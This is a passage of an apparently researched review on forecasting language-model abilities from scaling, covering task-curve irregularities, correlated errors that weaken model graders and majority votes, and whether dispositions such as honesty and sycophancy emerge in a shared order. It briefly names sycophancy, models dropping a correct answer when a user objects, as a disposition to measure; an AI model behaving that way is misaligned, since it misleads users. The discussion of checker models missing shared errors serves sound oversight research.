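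The results of Ruan and colleagues and of Lourie and colleagues are compatible because the two studies asked different questions. Ruan and colleagues measured how well a few numbers summarise finished models across a wide range of strength, and found that three components explain 97% of the variation. Lourie and colleagues asked whether accuracy on each task follows a curve that can be extended to larger models, and they counted sudden jumps as irregular. Ruan and colleagues report, however, that some apparent jumps follow a smooth S-shaped curve when enough models are included.

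Irregular curves are a smaller problem for a forecast based on a reference model than for one that extends the new model's own early curve. If accuracy on a task falls before it rises, extending the early curve gives the wrong answer. A forecast based on a reference model that has already passed through the dip can still be right, as long as the new model dips at the same stage. Neither method works when accuracy fluctuates heavily or shows no trend.

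A more serious problem for reference models is that trends on the same task can differ between experiments. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks used in two studies and highlighted three whose trends differed. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, accuracy changed direction in one study but improved cleanly in the other. The studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. Researchers should therefore use exactly the same test for the reference model and the new one.

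Matching models by loss also becomes unreliable when their training data differ. On CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, models trained on RedPajama seemed to improve faster than models trained on C4 when the team measured loss on C4, but the ranking reversed when it measured loss on code.

Multiple-choice scoring is another source of irregularity. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2025) points out that a score depends on the probabilities of specific wrong answers as well as the right one. If the right answer's probability rises from 30% to 35% but one wrong answer's rises from 25% to 40%, the model now gets the question wrong even though it has become more confident in the right answer.

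Predictions can improve when the models are trained in more similar ways. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2026) found that a two-parameter formula accurately describes how accuracy grows with training compute, in models with up to 17 billion parameters. The result holds for a fixed ratio of training tokens to model parameters, whereas Sloth has to model differences in that ratio.

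### Models that check or outvote one another

Developers often use one model to grade another's answers, or take a vote among several. Both methods work best when the models make different mistakes. A shared learning order makes different mistakes less likely, because a stronger model then correctly answers most of the questions that a weaker one does.

The table shows how often at least two of three models would be right. In the nested case, each model gets everything right that a weaker one does:

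| Accuracy of the three models | Independent errors | Nested errors |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, 80%, 80% | 90% | 80% |
| 60%, 70%, 80% | 79% | 70% |

When errors are nested, a majority vote is only as good as the second-best model. In the second row, the strongest model alone would do better than the vote.

Real models fall between these extremes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that when two models both get a question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer much more often than chance predicts. On one leaderboard, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Part of this agreement may come from wrong options that seem plausible to anyone. But agreement was higher between models from the same company, and between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

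The study also used one model's answers as the answer key for grading others. This method overrated models weaker than the grader and underrated stronger ones. Nested errors would produce this pattern. Suppose the grader is right on 80% of questions and the other model is right on 60%, all of which the grader also gets right. Both are wrong on 20%. If they give the same wrong answer to 60% of those questions, the grader marks another 12% of the weaker model's answers correct, so that model appears to score 72% instead of 60%. If the two models swap roles, they still agree on 72% of the questions, so the stronger one appears to score 72% instead of 80%.

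Goel and colleagues found a similar bias when models judged written answers without an answer key. They compared nine judges with 39 other models, and the judges' scores correlated at 0.84 on average with how similar the judged model was to the judge. Much of this correlation reflects accuracy, since strong models resemble strong judges, but controlling for accuracy still left correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama had scored 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41%.

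Another of their experiments indicates how nested the errors are. They trained strong models on labels from weaker ones across 15 language tasks. The weaker models averaged 79.2% accuracy, and the strong models reached 86.3% when trained on the true labels instead. At least one of the two was correct on 89.2% of questions, so only the weaker model was correct on about 3%. If their errors were independent, that figure would be about 11%.

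The strong models gained more from the weaker models' labels on tasks where the two made less similar mistakes. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the gap in accuracy.

Goel and colleagues found across 130 models that mistakes grow more similar as models improve. If this continues, adding another strong model as a checker will help less than its accuracy suggests. A shared learning order is only one possible cause, and it explains why models fail on the same questions but not why they choose the same wrong answers, which could come from similar training text. Both studies date from 2025, so their figures describe models much less capable than those of late 2026. Anyone who relies on a checker can measure the overlap directly by giving the checker and the model it checks the same questions with known answers, then counting how many of the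 model's errors the checker catches.

### Abilities and dispositions

The main studies of learning order tested abilities, not dispositions such as honesty or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Hacohen and colleagues measured classification, Choshen and colleagues measured grammar, and Liu and colleagues used only tasks with a correct answer. So their results don't show whether models acquire dispositions in a shared order.

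Ruan et al. and Maia Polo et al. included TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular misconceptions, but they used scores from finished models, which don't show the order in which the models learned. A low TruthfulQA score can reflect a lack of knowledge as well as a lack of honesty.

Pretraining order may predict dispositions less well than abilities. In Sloth, instruction tuning, which trains a pretrained model to follow requests, changed instruction following far more than model size or the amount of pretraining did. If later training shapes honesty and sycophancy in the same way, a pretraining run is the wrong reference for predicting them. A direct test would be to save checkpoints during that later training, repeat it with several seeds, and measure how often each checkpoint abandons a correct answer when a user objects.
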